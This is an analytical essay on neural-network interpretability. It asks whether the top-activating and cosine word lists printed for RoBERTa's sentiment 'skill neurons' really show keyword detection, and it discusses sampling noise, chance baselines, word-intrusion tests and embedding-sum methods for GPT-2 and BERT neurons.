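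To see what these neurons respond to, Dai and colleagues ranked whole sentences from the web that contained both names from the fact. For the capital of Azerbaijan, "Baku is the capital and largest city of Azerbaijan" had the highest average activation across that fact's neurons, at 9.40, and "Time for sunrise in Baku – Azerbaijan" had the lowest, at 0.54. This is a better test than a word list because every sentence contains both names, so a response to "Baku" or "Azerbaijan" alone cannot explain the difference. But the neurons could be responding to "capital", which appears in both of the top sentences and neither of the bottom ones.

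To change a stored answer, Dai and colleagues subtracted the word embedding of the old answer from the output weights of the relevant neurons and added the embedding of the new one. They did not compare any neuron's weights with the whole vocabulary.

*Finding Experts in Transformer Models* ranks units rather than words and uses maximum activations, as Wang and colleagues note earlier in their paper. A unit's score is its average precision, which is 1 if every sentence with the concept ranks above every sentence without it.

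The Apple study includes a direct test for keyword detection. For 1,344 of its concepts, the positive sentences contain a certain word in a certain sense and the negative sentences don't contain the word, so a pure keyword detector could score perfectly. For another 297 concepts, every sentence contains the same word, but only the positive ones use it in the chosen sense, such as "chair" meaning a professor's post rather than a piece of furniture. A pure keyword detector couldn't tell these positive sentences from the negative ones.

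In RoBERTa-base, the model that Wang and colleagues studied, 23 of the 1,344 easier concepts had a unit with an average precision of at least 0.997, and 11 of the 297 harder ones had a unit that reached at least 0.985. A few units therefore distinguish the senses of a word almost perfectly, although they might do so by responding to a neighbouring word such as "university". In the larger version of RoBERTa, nearly every easier concept had a unit above 0.90, while scores on the harder ones varied widely. This suggests that good word detectors are easier to find than units that distinguish a word's senses.

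Because the RoBERTa study credits its lists wrongly, the papers it cites contain no case in which either list correctly described a neuron whose function was already known. The lists may still be right, but without such a case it is hard to tell whether a neuron selects for no words or the list fails to show the words it selects for.

### The other experiments

Besides using word lists, Wang and colleagues tested whether a neuron could score well merely because it helps the model produce "Positive" or "Negative", the label words used in prompt tuning. They repeated the training with random words from the vocabulary as labels and compared the resulting rankings of neurons. The average rank correlation over all tasks was 0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The ranking therefore depends little on the label words.

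This is good evidence that the neurons are not tied to particular output words, but it doesn't show whether they detect keywords in the review. A neuron that counts words like "great" and "dull" would keep its rank whether the model had to answer "Positive" or an arbitrary noun.

Wang and colleagues also added normally distributed noise (mean 0, standard deviation 0.1) to the neurons' activations, starting with the most predictive neurons. Accuracy fell much faster than when they perturbed the neurons in random order, so the model does use its skill neurons for the task. They then kept only the top 2% of neurons active in the upper nine layers and fixed the others at their baselines. After new prompt tuning, the reduced model still reached 89.3% on SST-2. But a model could rely just as heavily on neurons that count keywords, so neither result shows whether the skill neurons are keyword detectors.

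The importance of the neurons also depends on the method used to select them. An earlier study by Morcos and colleagues found that selective neurons matter no more than others. When Wang and colleagues ranked RoBERTa's neurons by that study's measure of selectivity, adding noise to the top neurons did no more damage than adding it to random ones.

The transfer between sentiment tasks is somewhat more relevant to keywords. Adding noise to the neurons most predictive for SST-2 or IMDB also made the model worse on a set of tweets, more so than adding noise to neurons from other types of task. Neurons that responded only to the vocabulary of film reviews, such as "masterpiece" or "unwatchable", should be of little use for tweets, so the transfer makes a film-specific word detector unlikely. The neurons could still be counting general words like "great", "love" and "terrible", which are common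 in both reviews and tweets.

Wang and colleagues also asked whether the skill neurons exist before prompt tuning. They searched for them using random vectors instead of trained soft prompts, and using prompts in ordinary words. They then repeated the random-vector search in an untrained model. The table gives the best neuron's score on tasks with two labels, where guessing would get 50%.

| Task | Untrained model, random prompts | Trained model, random prompts | Trained model, prompt in words | Trained model, trained prompts |
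|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 52.8% | 78.1% | 83.3% | 91.6% |
| IMDB | 58.0% | 76.7% | 75.1% | 92.0% |
| QNLI | 54.3% | 69.5% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| AG News | 62.7% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| DBpedia | 60.9% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

The jump from 52.8% to 78.1% on SST-2 supports the view that the neurons acquire most of their predictive power in pre-training, before any training on sentiment labels. Neurons that Wang and colleagues found with soft prompts were also important in versions of RoBERTa that they adapted by two other methods, neither of which changes the neurons' weights. Trained prompts add another 13.5 points on SST-2, so some of the predictive power was not there before prompt training, but they add only one to three points on the topic tasks.

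None of this shows whether the neuron tallies sentiment words or responds to the meaning of the whole review. Pre-training could teach a model that "great" and "superb" appear in similar contexts, but it could equally teach the model how "not" changes the meaning of a phrase.

The untrained model's best neuron reached 62.7% on AG News and 60.9% on DBpedia, although random weights contain no knowledge of English. Untrained attention probably spreads about equally over all the words of a text, so the state at the soft prompt becomes a blend of their embeddings. Articles about sport and business contain different words and so produce slightly different blends. Among tens of thousands of neurons, a few will respond to the difference by chance and act as crude bag-of-words units. Information about words can thus reach a soft prompt easily even in an untrained model, and training presumably makes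 the transfer far more efficient.

### Later work on skill neurons

Wang and colleagues presented their paper at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in December 2022. They acknowledged that they had tested only one model, on English text and classification tasks. That model, RoBERTa-base, was three years old at the time and is tiny by current standards, so the result is now mainly of historical interest as an example of how researchers used word lists.

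In *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, Ackermann and Ohmer (2023) repeated the search for skill neurons in RoBERTa-base with 100 soft prompts and extended it to T5, a Google model with separate parts for processing input and producing output. They found a small number of highly predictive neurons in both models, mostly in the upper layers. The neuron rankings were again similar for tasks of the same type.

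They also tested the models on adversarial data, which comes closer to a test of keyword dependence. The sentences were altered with synonyms, typing errors, paraphrases or distracting additions that should leave the right answer unchanged. On the altered SST-2 sentences, RoBERTa's accuracy was 45.3% and T5's was 45.4%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The neurons that were most predictive on the normal data were also among the most predictive on the altered data in T5, but not in RoBERTa.

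If a neuron follows the attitude of a passage, its response should change little when words are misspelled or replaced with synonyms, so this result suggests that RoBERTa's skill neurons depend on wording more than the word lists imply. But the result isn't conclusive, because adversarial datasets consist of changes known to mislead models. Earlier layers may already have misrepresented the passage, and the neuron may be responding correctly to their output. Ackermann and Ohmer's findings also concern the ranking of many neurons across several tasks, not the one neuron whose words Wang and colleagues printed.

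*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) raises the separate question of whether the top neuron deserves so much attention. The researchers ranked the 352,256 feed-forward neurons in Meta's Llama2-7B by how well they indicate a language skill, divided the ranking into groups of 64, and tested how well each group could do the task. Accuracy declined only gradually from the best groups to the worst, and even the worst did better than guessing. They conclude that skill neurons are widespread and can substitute for one another. If the same is true of RoBERTa, a word list for its best sentiment neuron describes one of many neurons with similar information, and the next-ranked neuron might have quite different words.

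*Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (2025) also looks for skill neurons beyond classification tasks. It searches for neurons whose activations correlate with a separate measure of the skill, on tasks that include arithmetic and SkillMix, which tests whether a model can combine several skills. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, only a very small fraction of neurons had high correlations.

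No one seems to have repeated the tests with the two word lists on a newer model, so the published evidence from them is still limited to one neuron per task in RoBERTa-base.

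## Whether the published RoBERTa lists are free of sentiment

Several words in Wang and colleagues' SST-2 lists plainly convey sentiment, although the team concluded that the words convey none. On a generous reading, half of the ten tokens with the lowest cosine similarity to the neuron's weights are negative ("sham", "bogus", "uneven", "arbitrarily" and "unnatural"), and a critic could use most of these about a bad film. Half of the ten tokens with the lowest average activation are also negative on the same reading ("repression", "illegal", "regime", "abusers" and "refuse").

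The lists don't have praise at the ends opposite the criticism, as they should if the neuron separated good words from bad ones. The highest cosines belong to all-caps fragments such as "AGES" and "UNCH". The words with the highest average activations include "mafia" and "tired", and "tired" is a common complaint about film plots.

### The chance of five negative words in ten

Suppose the neuron has nothing to do with sentiment and its ten lowest tokens are a random draw from the vocabulary. If a share p of all tokens is negative, the probability of drawing five or more negative ones is

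P = sum over k from 5 to 10 of C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of ten. If 10% of tokens are negative, P is about 0.0016. If 5% are, it is about 0.00006. These figures, like the other probabilities and counts below, are an original calculation and do not come from Wang and colleagues.

The lists for the four tasks without a sentiment label give a rough idea of the right value for p. Wang and colleagues printed 16 such lists, with about 160 tokens. Seven of them seem clearly negative: "screwed", "ruin", "spite", "avoid", "apocalypse", "fight" and "Crash". A more generous reader might add "resistance", "shrinking", "spoof", "Gross" and "desert". The negative share is therefore between 4% and 8%, so 5% and 10% are reasonable values to try.

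The same comparison also weakens the result. Three of the seven clear cases, "screwed", "ruin" and "spite", are in the list of words with the lowest average activations for MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A generous reader would also count "resistance" and "shrinking" in that list, for a total of five, as many as in either SST-2 list. A stricter reader, who rejects "regime", "refuse" and "arbitrarily", would count four negative words in the SST-2 cosine list and three in the SST-2 average-activation list, the same number as in the MNLI list.

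### Objections to the calculation

The most obvious weakness is that the label "negative" was chosen after the words were known. Someone looking for a theme in ten words can pick from many and count borderline words as fitting it. The five words from the average-activation list fit "politics and law" at least as well as "negative", and "official", from the same list, would be a sixth word that fits. The words also describe unpleasant subjects more than they express a poor opinion. A favourable review of a film about a dictatorship could contain "regime" and "repression".

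The seven tasks have four lists each, so there were also 28 lists in which a pattern could appear by chance. If 10% of tokens are negative, the chance that at least one of 28 random lists contains five or more negative tokens is about 0.045. Correcting for all 28 lists may be too strict, since sentiment is the obvious theme to look for in a sentiment neuron and two of its four lists show it.

The interpretation also depends on the neuron's sign, which is unreported. Negative words at the bottom of the list fit a neuron that is high on praise, but if the neuron is high on criticism, they are evidence against the idea that it selects for negative words. Because either end could have seemed meaningful, the chance of finding an apparent pattern is roughly doubled.

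The most serious problem is that the ten tokens are not independent draws. Tokens with similar embeddings have similar cosines with any vector, so if "sham" is near the bottom of the list, "bogus" will probably be there too. This effect can be strong, and it probably explains why nine tokens at the top of the same list are fragments in capitals. If 10% of the vocabulary were in capitals, the binomial formula would give nine or more a probability of about one in 100 million, but hardly anyone would conclude that this neuron's function is to detect capital letters.

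One crude correction is to count "sham" and "bogus" as one draw, and "uneven", "arbitrarily" and "unnatural" as another. The list then has seven draws, two of them negative, which is unremarkable.

| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| Five or more negative of ten, 5% of tokens negative | 0.00006 |
| Five or more of ten, 10% negative | 0.0016 |
| Five or more of ten, 20% negative | 0.033 |
| Four or more of ten (strict count, cosine list), 10% negative | 0.013 |
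| Three or more of ten (strict count, average-activation list), 10% negative | 0.070 |
| Five or more of ten in at least one of 28 lists, 10% negative | 0.045 |
| Two or more of seven, related words merged, 10% negative | 0.15 |

The probability therefore depends almost entirely on assumptions that the published lists cannot settle. The lists do contain sentiment words, so it is wrong to say they contain none. But they are weak evidence that the neuron selects for such words, and the cosine list is only slightly better evidence than the average-activation list.

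### The IMDB neuron and its farewells

The lists can also mislead in the opposite way, by suggesting a function the neuron does not have. For the top skill neuron on IMDB, the tokens with the lowest average activations are "goodbye", "concludes", "bye", "Congratulations", "Fare", "farewell", "BY" and "ceremony". "Congratulations" appears twice in the list because RoBERTa has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. "Fare" is probably the first part of "Farewell".

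This list has the clearest theme of any published average-activation list, and the theme is farewells, not sentiment. Yet the neuron's activation at a soft prompt classifies 92.0% of film reviews correctly, and few reviews contain a farewell. Someone who saw only this list would call it a farewell neuron. Its cosine lists are also unrelated to farewells: the top includes "legged", "turnout" and "ladder", and the bottom includes "Tripoli" and "Lima".

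The theme may still be real. The neuron may have low activations where a text or an event ends, and this may be connected to how reviewers announce their verdict. Or the neuron may have two unrelated functions. In either case, a coherent list describes some of the neuron's behaviour at those words but does not explain how the neuron predicts the label.

Average-activation lists can still correct a mistaken description. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes neurons that seemed to respond to the names of particular types of athlete. The tokens with the highest average activations showed that these neurons responded to sport more generally. The list helped because it included words other than the names that had suggested the first description.

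### Why rare tokens fill the lists

Sampling noise is one likely reason the published average-activation lists contain so many odd fragments. An average over few occurrences is unreliable, and ranking by average selects the most extreme values, including those that are extreme by chance.

Suppose a neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the current token. Its average over n independent occurrences of a token then has a standard error of 1/√n, which is 0.5 for a token that occurs four times and 0.05 for one that occurs 400 times. If the noise is roughly normal, the largest of 20,000 such averages is typically about four standard errors above the true mean. If every token occurs four times, the top token's average will therefore be about 2 above the true mean by chance.

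If we add "great" to this example, with 400 occurrences and a true average of 1, the effect is large and reliable, at 20 standard errors above zero. But about 450 of the 20,000 rare tokens will have averages above 1 by chance, so "great" would rank near 450th. It would need a true average of about 1.65 to enter the top ten. A list of the ten highest averages could therefore contain no sentiment words even if the neuron responded strongly to "great".

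The noise can be worse in real text, because all four occurrences of an unusual name may be in one review. They would then share a context and provide little more information than a single occurrence.

Noise should affect the top of the list more than the bottom. RoBERTa's activation function has no upper limit, but its lowest value is about −0.17, so a few chance occurrences can raise a token's average a lot but cannot lower it much. In the SST-2 lists, six of the ten highest entries are fragments ("oster", "iddled", "af", "aley", "dep" and "ophobic"), but only one of the ten lowest is ("ensible"). The lowest entries also include "should" and "called", which are common in most kinds of text. Noise would explain this pattern, but that is only a guess because Wang and colleagues do not report how often each token occurred.

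The simplest of three precautions that would reduce the problem is a minimum count. If every token must occur at least 100 times, the standard error is at most 0.1 and the largest of 20,000 chance averages falls from about 2 to about 0.4. But a minimum count also removes rare words with strong sentiment, such as "execrable". Studies of word vectors have used similar limits. For example, *Word Equations* (2020) drew the candidates for a test of interpretability from the 20,000 most frequent words.

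Shrinkage keeps the rare tokens but pulls their averages towards the overall average:

adjusted average = (n × token average + k × overall average) / (n + k)

The constant k is the variance of activations within a token divided by the variance of the true averages between tokens. If the variance within a token is 1 and the variance between tokens is 0.04, k is 25. With an overall average of 0, the average for a token with four occurrences drops from 2 to 0.28. The average for "great", which has 400 occurrences, drops only from 1 to 0.94, so "great" then ranks well above the rarer token.

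A shuffled baseline shows how extreme the averages in a list would be by chance. The analyst keeps the tokens in place, reassigns the activations to positions at random, recomputes the list and repeats this many times. Only averages beyond the range of the shuffled lists need an explanation. Shifting the whole sequence of activations within a text is better than shuffling each value separately, because it preserves the similarity between neighbouring activations.

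Shuffling deals with noise in the averages, but readers may also find themes in lists that have none. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends using randomized autoencoder components and randomized language models to check for different sources of apparent interpretability. The equivalent for word lists would be to print them for randomly chosen neurons in the same layer and for neurons in an untrained RoBERTa. If many of those lists also contained five negative words, the SST-2 lists would need no special explanation.

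Some formulas have the opposite bias and favour common words. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) score a token by adding up the neuron's activations on it and dividing the sum by the number of tokens in the corpus instead of the number of times that token occurs. In a corpus of a million tokens, "the" would score 0.005 if it occurred 50,000 times with an activation of 0.1, and "great" would score 0.0012 if it occurred 400 times with an activation of 3. "The" would rank higher, although the neuron is 30 times as active on "great".

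### The soft prompt and the words

Even if the lists had no noise and no sentiment words, the neuron could still depend on keywords. Both lists concern the words themselves, but the neuron predicts the label at a soft prompt, where the review can affect it only through attention.

The difference is easy to see in a simplified model with a single attention step. At the soft prompt, attention adds up the embeddings e_j of the words in the review, after it has given each a weight α_j and transformed it with a learned matrix W. If s is the vector of the soft prompt itself, the sum inside the neuron's activation function is (leaving out the bias)

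K·s + sum over words j of α_j (K·W e_j)

A word's influence on the neuron at the soft prompt therefore depends on K·W e_j, while the cosine list depends on K·e_j. These can be completely different. For example, let K be (1, 0) and W swap a vector's two coordinates, so that W(0, 1) = (1, 0). For simplicity, suppose the state at each word is the word's embedding.

| Word | Embedding | Cosine with K | Sum inside f at the word | K·W e_j at the soft prompt |
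|---|---|---|---|---|
| village | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| great | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| awful | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| official | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | 0 |

This neuron is built to only tally "great" against "awful" at the soft prompt. Yet "village" is at the top of both lists, and neither "great" nor "awful" stands out in either. An analyst who saw the lists would wrongly conclude that the neuron does not respond to sentiment words.

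RoBERTa has 12 layers with many attention heads, so no single matrix W carries information from the words to the soft prompt, and the state at a word contains much more than the word's embedding. This complexity makes the mismatch harder to calculate but gives no reason to expect it to disappear. The complexity may also explain why the lists for the topic neurons contain so few words about sport or business.

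A more suitable word list would be based on the neuron's activation at the soft prompt. The analyst could remove each word from a review in turn, rerun the model and record how much that activation changes. The average change for each word would show which words the neuron depends on, regardless of where in the model they influence it. If the neuron tallies keywords, words like "great" and "awful" should appear at the ends of the list. A contextual sentiment neuron might produce a similar list, since removing "great" often changes the verdict too. Telling the two apart would still require changes in word order.

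### Scoring a list without knowing its source

Researchers who use word lists can judge them more fairly by choosing a published sentiment lexicon in advance, mixing the neuron's lists with those of many other neurons, and letting a program count the matches. This keeps them from choosing a theme to fit the words. Hu and Liu's *Opinion Lexicon*, which accompanies their 2004 paper on customer reviews, would be a sensible choice. *Lexicon based sentiment analysis* (Khoo and JohnKhan, 2018) compared six lexicons on Amazon product reviews and news headlines. Four, including Hu and Liu's, classified 75% to 77% of the product reviews correctly when different kinds of sentiment words had suitable weights. Without training data to set the weights, Hu and Liu's was the most accurate for simple counts of positive and negative words.

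Which SST-2 words count as negative depends on the matching rule. Hu and Liu's negative list contains "bogus" and "illegal". It has "arbitrary" and "abuse" but not "arbitrarily" or "abusers", so a program that accepts only exact matches would miss two of the ten words that seemed negative. Hu and Liu's list also lacks "mafia", one of the apparent counterexamples at the top of the average-activation list.

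A lexicon mislabels some words, especially in a new domain. Hu and Liu's lexicon counts "funny", "fictional" and "flair" as negative, which makes little sense for film reviews. It would also match "Gross" and "desert" in the lists for AG News. But the same errors apply to every neuron, so they matter less when testing whether one neuron's list has more matches than the others. A person who judges each word knowing that the neuron predicts sentiment may be more lenient with that neuron than with the rest.

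### The word-intrusion test

A lexicon can detect only a theme that someone thought of beforehand. The word-intrusion test measures whether a list has any theme that people recognise. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues devised the test in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) for topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into "topics". They showed people a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, in random order, and asked which word did not belong. Most people readily pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". The intruder had a low probability in that topic but a high one in another, so that it did not stand out merely because it was rare.

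The score is

precision = (people who pick the intruder) / (people who take the test)

and guessing would give about 17%. Eight paid workers judged each set of words. In one topic, the five real words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder. The topic model had put it there, so the topic scored badly even though four of its five words have an obvious theme.

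A useful check on the RoBERTa lists is to add an unrelated word and see whether people can pick it out. If Wang and colleagues printed their words in order of rank, the four lowest on the SST-2 cosine list are "sham", "Nicol", "bogus" and "Rox". If we added "pepper", few people would know which word to remove, because the negative theme appears only when the reader selects the words that fit it. For the IMDB neuron, the four lowest would be "goodbye", "concludes", "bye" and "Congratulations", and "pepper" would be easy to spot. The IMDB list, with its farewell theme, would probably pass and the SST-2 list would probably fail, which shows that the test measures coherence and cannot establish whether the theme makes the neuron useful.

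Chang and colleagues found a similar gap between coherence and usefulness in topic models. Models that better predicted unseen documents often had topics that people found less coherent. There is therefore no reason to expect a neuron with 91.6% accuracy to have a readable word list, or to think it encodes something deeper than words if the list is unreadable.

They also removed very common words, words that occurred in fewer than five documents, and proper nouns, because early versions of the test had required too much encyclopedic knowledge. They told people to consider only the words' meaning, not their spelling. For neurons, an intruder should match the other tokens in form, because a lower-case word among "AGES", "GES" and "ITIES" would stand out whatever it meant.

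Other researchers soon applied the test to the individual dimensions of word vectors. In *SPINE* (2017), the intruder was a word that ranked in the lower half of the dimension under test and in the top tenth of at least one other dimension. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) used the language model GPT-3.5 in place of people and got results consistent with those of three human annotators. The researchers asked each question five times so that the intruder appeared in every position. They also found that a component is usually interpretable in only one direction. If neurons are similar, the lack of praise at the top of the SST-2 lists is not a strong reason to dismiss the negative words at the bottom.

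In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used whole passages instead of words to test sparse autoencoder features from SmolLM2, a small current language model with 135 million parameters. Each question had four 32-token passages that activate a feature and one intruder that does not. The active tokens were marked in the four passages, and random tokens were marked in the intruder. Paulo and Belrose used passages because many features are active on several tokens in a context, often adjacent ones.

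Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features and picked the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Scores from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so researchers could probably automate the test for thousands of features or neurons.

They also tested weaker activations, dividing each feature's activations into ten bands by strength and drawing all four active passages from the same band. Human accuracy was 78% for the strongest band, compared with 65% on average. A list of the top ten tokens may therefore make a unit look more coherent than it is over its whole range. Passages are also a fairer test of a contextual sentiment neuron, because "I kept checking my watch" and "a waste of two hours" share a theme that no list of single words could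 show.

### Semantic entropy

Takahashi and colleagues proposed a measure that requires neither people nor a chosen theme. They needed it to compare an ordinary language model with models they had designed to have neurons as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features. Most layers in these models keep only the 64 largest values of the state at each position and set the rest to zero. In their paper, a neuron is one dimension of this state, not a feed-forward unit.

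Their first measure, token entropy, takes a neuron's average activation on each token w, scales these averages into shares p_w that add up to 1, and computes −Σ_w p_w log p_w. It is low if a few tokens account for most of the activation, so a keyword detector should have low token entropy whether or not its keywords have anything in common.

Semantic entropy concerns whether they do. For each neuron, Takahashi and colleagues selected the tokens with average activations above a threshold, computed the cosine similarity of the embeddings for every pair, and sorted the pairs into 1,000 narrow bins by similarity. Each pair counts in proportion to the product of the two tokens' frequencies. If q_i is the share of the total weight in bin i, then

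semantic entropy = −(sum over bins i of q_i log₂ q_i)

The average was about 4.3 to 4.4 in every layer of an ordinary 24-layer model and 3.0 to 3.7 in the sparse models, except in their last two layers, which were not sparse and had higher averages. Takahashi and colleagues take the lower averages as a sign that the sparse neurons respond to more coherent sets of tokens.

However, the entropy is low whenever all pairs are about equally similar, even if none are very similar. If every pair in a set of unrelated words had a cosine of 0.05, all the weight would be in one bin and the entropy would be 0, which would suggest perfect coherence. A set made up of two groups of synonyms, with half the weight at 0.8 and half at 0.1, would have an entropy of 1. Real similarities vary more than this, but an analyst should still report the average similarity too and compare it with that of random tokens.

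The weighting also lets one very common token dominate the sum. As written, the formula pairs each token with itself. If a neuron's selected tokens were "the", with 50,000 occurrences, and "great", with 400, the pair of "the" with itself would have 98% of the weight and the entropy would be close to 0.

Takahashi and colleagues also tested some of their interpretations by intervention. They chose neurons with low semantic entropy and named each after the tokens with the highest average activations. For each neuron, they then raised its activation at every position while the model continued "Once upon a time". With a neuron labelled "number", the model produced a stream of number words such as "seventeen", "five" and "fourteen". With one labelled "work", it wrote about a power plant and a huge engine, which fits the label more loosely.

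Those results support using word lists to label neurons in a model trained to be sparse, at least for the few examples shown. Semantic entropy would be less informative for a sentiment neuron in an ordinary model, because words like "great" and "awful" occur in similar contexts and often have similar embeddings. A neuron that responded to both could score as well as one that responded only to praise.

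## Words read from a neuron's weights in BERT, GPT-2 and newer models

The choice of corpus can distort an average-activation list but not a cosine list, which depends instead on assumptions about the state x that reaches the neuron. With K for the neuron's input weights and b for its bias, the sum inside the activation function is

x·K + b = ‖x‖ ‖K‖ cos(x, K) + b

A cosine list puts a token's embedding in the place of x and ignores both ‖x‖ and b.

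The embedding approximates x well only near the bottom of the model. Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, note that the state in GPT-2's higher layers already points towards the words likely to come next. A neuron there may have input weights close to the embedding of "again" because it responds when "again" is likely to come next, even though the current word is "once".

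An embedding's length can also change the order. Suppose K has length 1. A token whose embedding has length 1 and a cosine of 0.3 contributes 0.3 to the sum, while one whose embedding has length 2 and a cosine of 0.2 contributes 0.4, so the token lower on the list activates the neuron more. GPT-2 rescales the state before each feed-forward layer, which would remove the effect of length if the state contained only an embedding. But attention has usually added to the state by then, and a longer embedding makes up a larger share of the total.

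The bias adds the same amount for every token, so it doesn't change their order, but it affects whether the top word activates the neuron. If the top word contributes 2 and the bias is −3, the neuron stays inactive on every word in the list unless the context contributes more than 1.

### How high a cosine can be by chance

The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√d. In BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 small, d is 768, so the standard deviation is 0.036. But a cosine list shows only the most extreme values, and the largest of 50,000 random draws is typically about 4.2 standard deviations above the average. The top token would therefore have a cosine of about 0.15 even if the neuron were unrelated to any word, and the tenth would have about 0.13.

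| Model | Dimensions | Tokens in vocabulary | Standard deviation | Highest cosine expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 30,522 | 0.036 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 50,257 | 0.036 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2,304 | 256,000 | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 0.016 | 0.07 |

A top cosine of 0.15 is thus unremarkable in BERT but more than twice the chance level in Llama. Wang and colleagues printed RoBERTa's lists without the cosines, so readers can't make this comparison for their sentiment neuron.

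Real embeddings, however, are not random vectors. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) give the example of "sofa", whose embedding has a cosine of 0.67 with "couch", 0.33 with "pillows" and 0.15 with "unit". About half of BERT's vocabulary has a cosine between 0.1 and 0.2 with "sofa", whereas about 0.3% of random vectors would exceed 0.1. Much of the vocabulary apparently shares a common direction, and a neuron whose weights point slightly in that direction will have positive cosines with thousands of unrelated words.

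Rare tokens cause a different problem because they cluster. In the same embedding space, non-English symbols and tokens that BERT never uses form two clusters with about 7,000 members. If a neuron's weights happen to point slightly towards one of these clusters, its members can fill the list together. The capitalized fragments at the top of RoBERTa's SST-2 list may be such a cluster.

An analyst should therefore measure the chance level on the model itself. The analyst can subtract the average embedding from every token's embedding, which removes the common direction, then shuffle the entries of K many times and make a cosine list for each shuffled version.

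### Why "good" and "bad" can be neighbours

Opposites often have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts. Both "good" and "bad" can follow "very" or precede "acting".

For a simple model, let t be the part that the two words share, roughly "a verdict on quality", and let s be the part that separates praise from criticism. Then "good" is t + s and "bad" is t − s. If t and s are perpendicular, with lengths 2 and 1, the cosine between the two words is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. Three neurons with different input weights would have these cosines:

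| Input weights | Cosine with "good" | Cosine with "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| t only | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| s only | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| t/2 + s | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The neuron with weights t responds to any verdict, positive or negative, so "good" and "bad" both belong at the top of its list. The neuron with weights t/2 + s is harder to recognise. Since chance alone produces 0.15, "bad" at 0.32 could well appear near the top with "good", which would suggest that the neuron doesn't distinguish between them. But the products with its weights are 3 for "good" and 1 for "bad", so with a bias of −2 the neuron is active on "good" and inactive on "bad".

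A neuron that responds much more strongly to praise than to criticism can therefore have a cosine list that mixes positive and negative words. The evidence is clearer when praise and criticism are at opposite ends of the list, as they would be for the neuron whose weights are s only.

### Sums of word embeddings in GPT-2's first layer

A cosine list is best suited to the first layer, where the state has changed least. Knittel and colleagues tested how much of a neuron's input weights in GPT-2 small they could explain with words alone. They took the idea from vector symbolic architectures, a style of computing in which the sum of several vectors stands for a set of concepts. Because the vectors are nearly perpendicular, the sum has a clearly positive dot product with each member of the set and a dot product near zero with other vectors. A neuron whose weights are the sum of the embeddings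 of "Chris", "Kevin" and "Jeff" would respond to any of those names.

For each neuron in the first feed-forward layer, the procedure went through the most similar token embeddings in order and added each one to a running sum if it brought the sum closer to the neuron's weights. It discarded tokens with a cosine below 0.05 and kept those between 0.05 and 0.1 only if they improved the match by more than 0.04. It did not weight the tokens, because a weighted sum of enough vectors can match any vector.

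The sum for neuron 1844 consisted largely of first names, most of them male, with exceptions such as "Rebecca", and had a cosine similarity of 0.69 with the neuron's weights. Neuronpedia, a website that collects descriptions of neurons and features, describes the same neuron as responding to "first names of people". The sum for another neuron included "remarked", "commented", "complained" and "said", and reached 0.63. More than 80% of the first-layer neurons reached at least 0.5, although some of those matches also used outputs of attention heads.

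These numbers look impressive next to a chance level of 0.15, but that is the chance level for a single token. If a sum contains m unit vectors whose average cosine with the weights is c, and whose average cosine with each other is r, the cosine of the sum with the weights is

m c / √(m + m(m − 1) r)

Knittel and colleagues report no random baseline, but this formula gives a rough one. Among 50,000 random vectors, the 40 closest to any given neuron have an average cosine of about 0.12 with it and about 0.015 with each other. Their sum has a cosine of about 0.6 with the neuron. A cosine of 0.61 between a neuron and the sum of "CNN", "Cold", "NBC", "lying", "TRUMP" and further tokens may therefore be no better than chance, depending on how many tokens the sum contains.

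The name neuron is more convincing because its words share a theme. Similar vectors overlap, so adding more of them improves the match with the neuron's weights only a little. If 40 names had an average cosine of 0.3 with each other, each would need an average cosine of about 0.39 with the weights for their sum to reach 0.69. An average that high would almost never occur by chance. The shared theme and the independent description on Neuronpedia are better evidence than the cosine of 0.69.

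Words explain less in the layers above. In the middle layers, only 30% to 50% of neurons had a match of 0.3 or more, even when the sums could include the output weights of earlier neurons and attention heads. One neuron in the second layer had a cosine of 0.91 with a combination of two first-layer neurons, both with a negative sign, so it responds when those two are inactive. Ranking words by cosine would still produce a list of ten for this neuron, but the list would not show that the neuron depends mainly on other neurons.

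### The words nearest to a BERT neuron's best input

Baeumel and colleagues searched for the input that activates a neuron most and then looked for the words nearest to it, rather than comparing words with the neuron's weights. They call this method feature textualization.

The researchers gave BERT a single position to fill between its usual start and end markers, and allowed the input there to be any weighted mixture of the 30,522 vocabulary items rather than one word. Starting from a random mixture, they changed it in 5,000 small steps, each in the direction that raised the chosen neuron's activation. They did this for 924 neurons, a tenth of the 768 in each of BERT's 12 layers. Each neuron in their study is a single dimension of a layer's feed-forward output, so it combines contributions a_i V_i from all 3,072 hidden units.

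| Average over the neurons | Optimised input | Most activating word |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Cosine with the nearest word | 0.124 | 1 |
| Length of the input vector | 21.8 | 16.9 |

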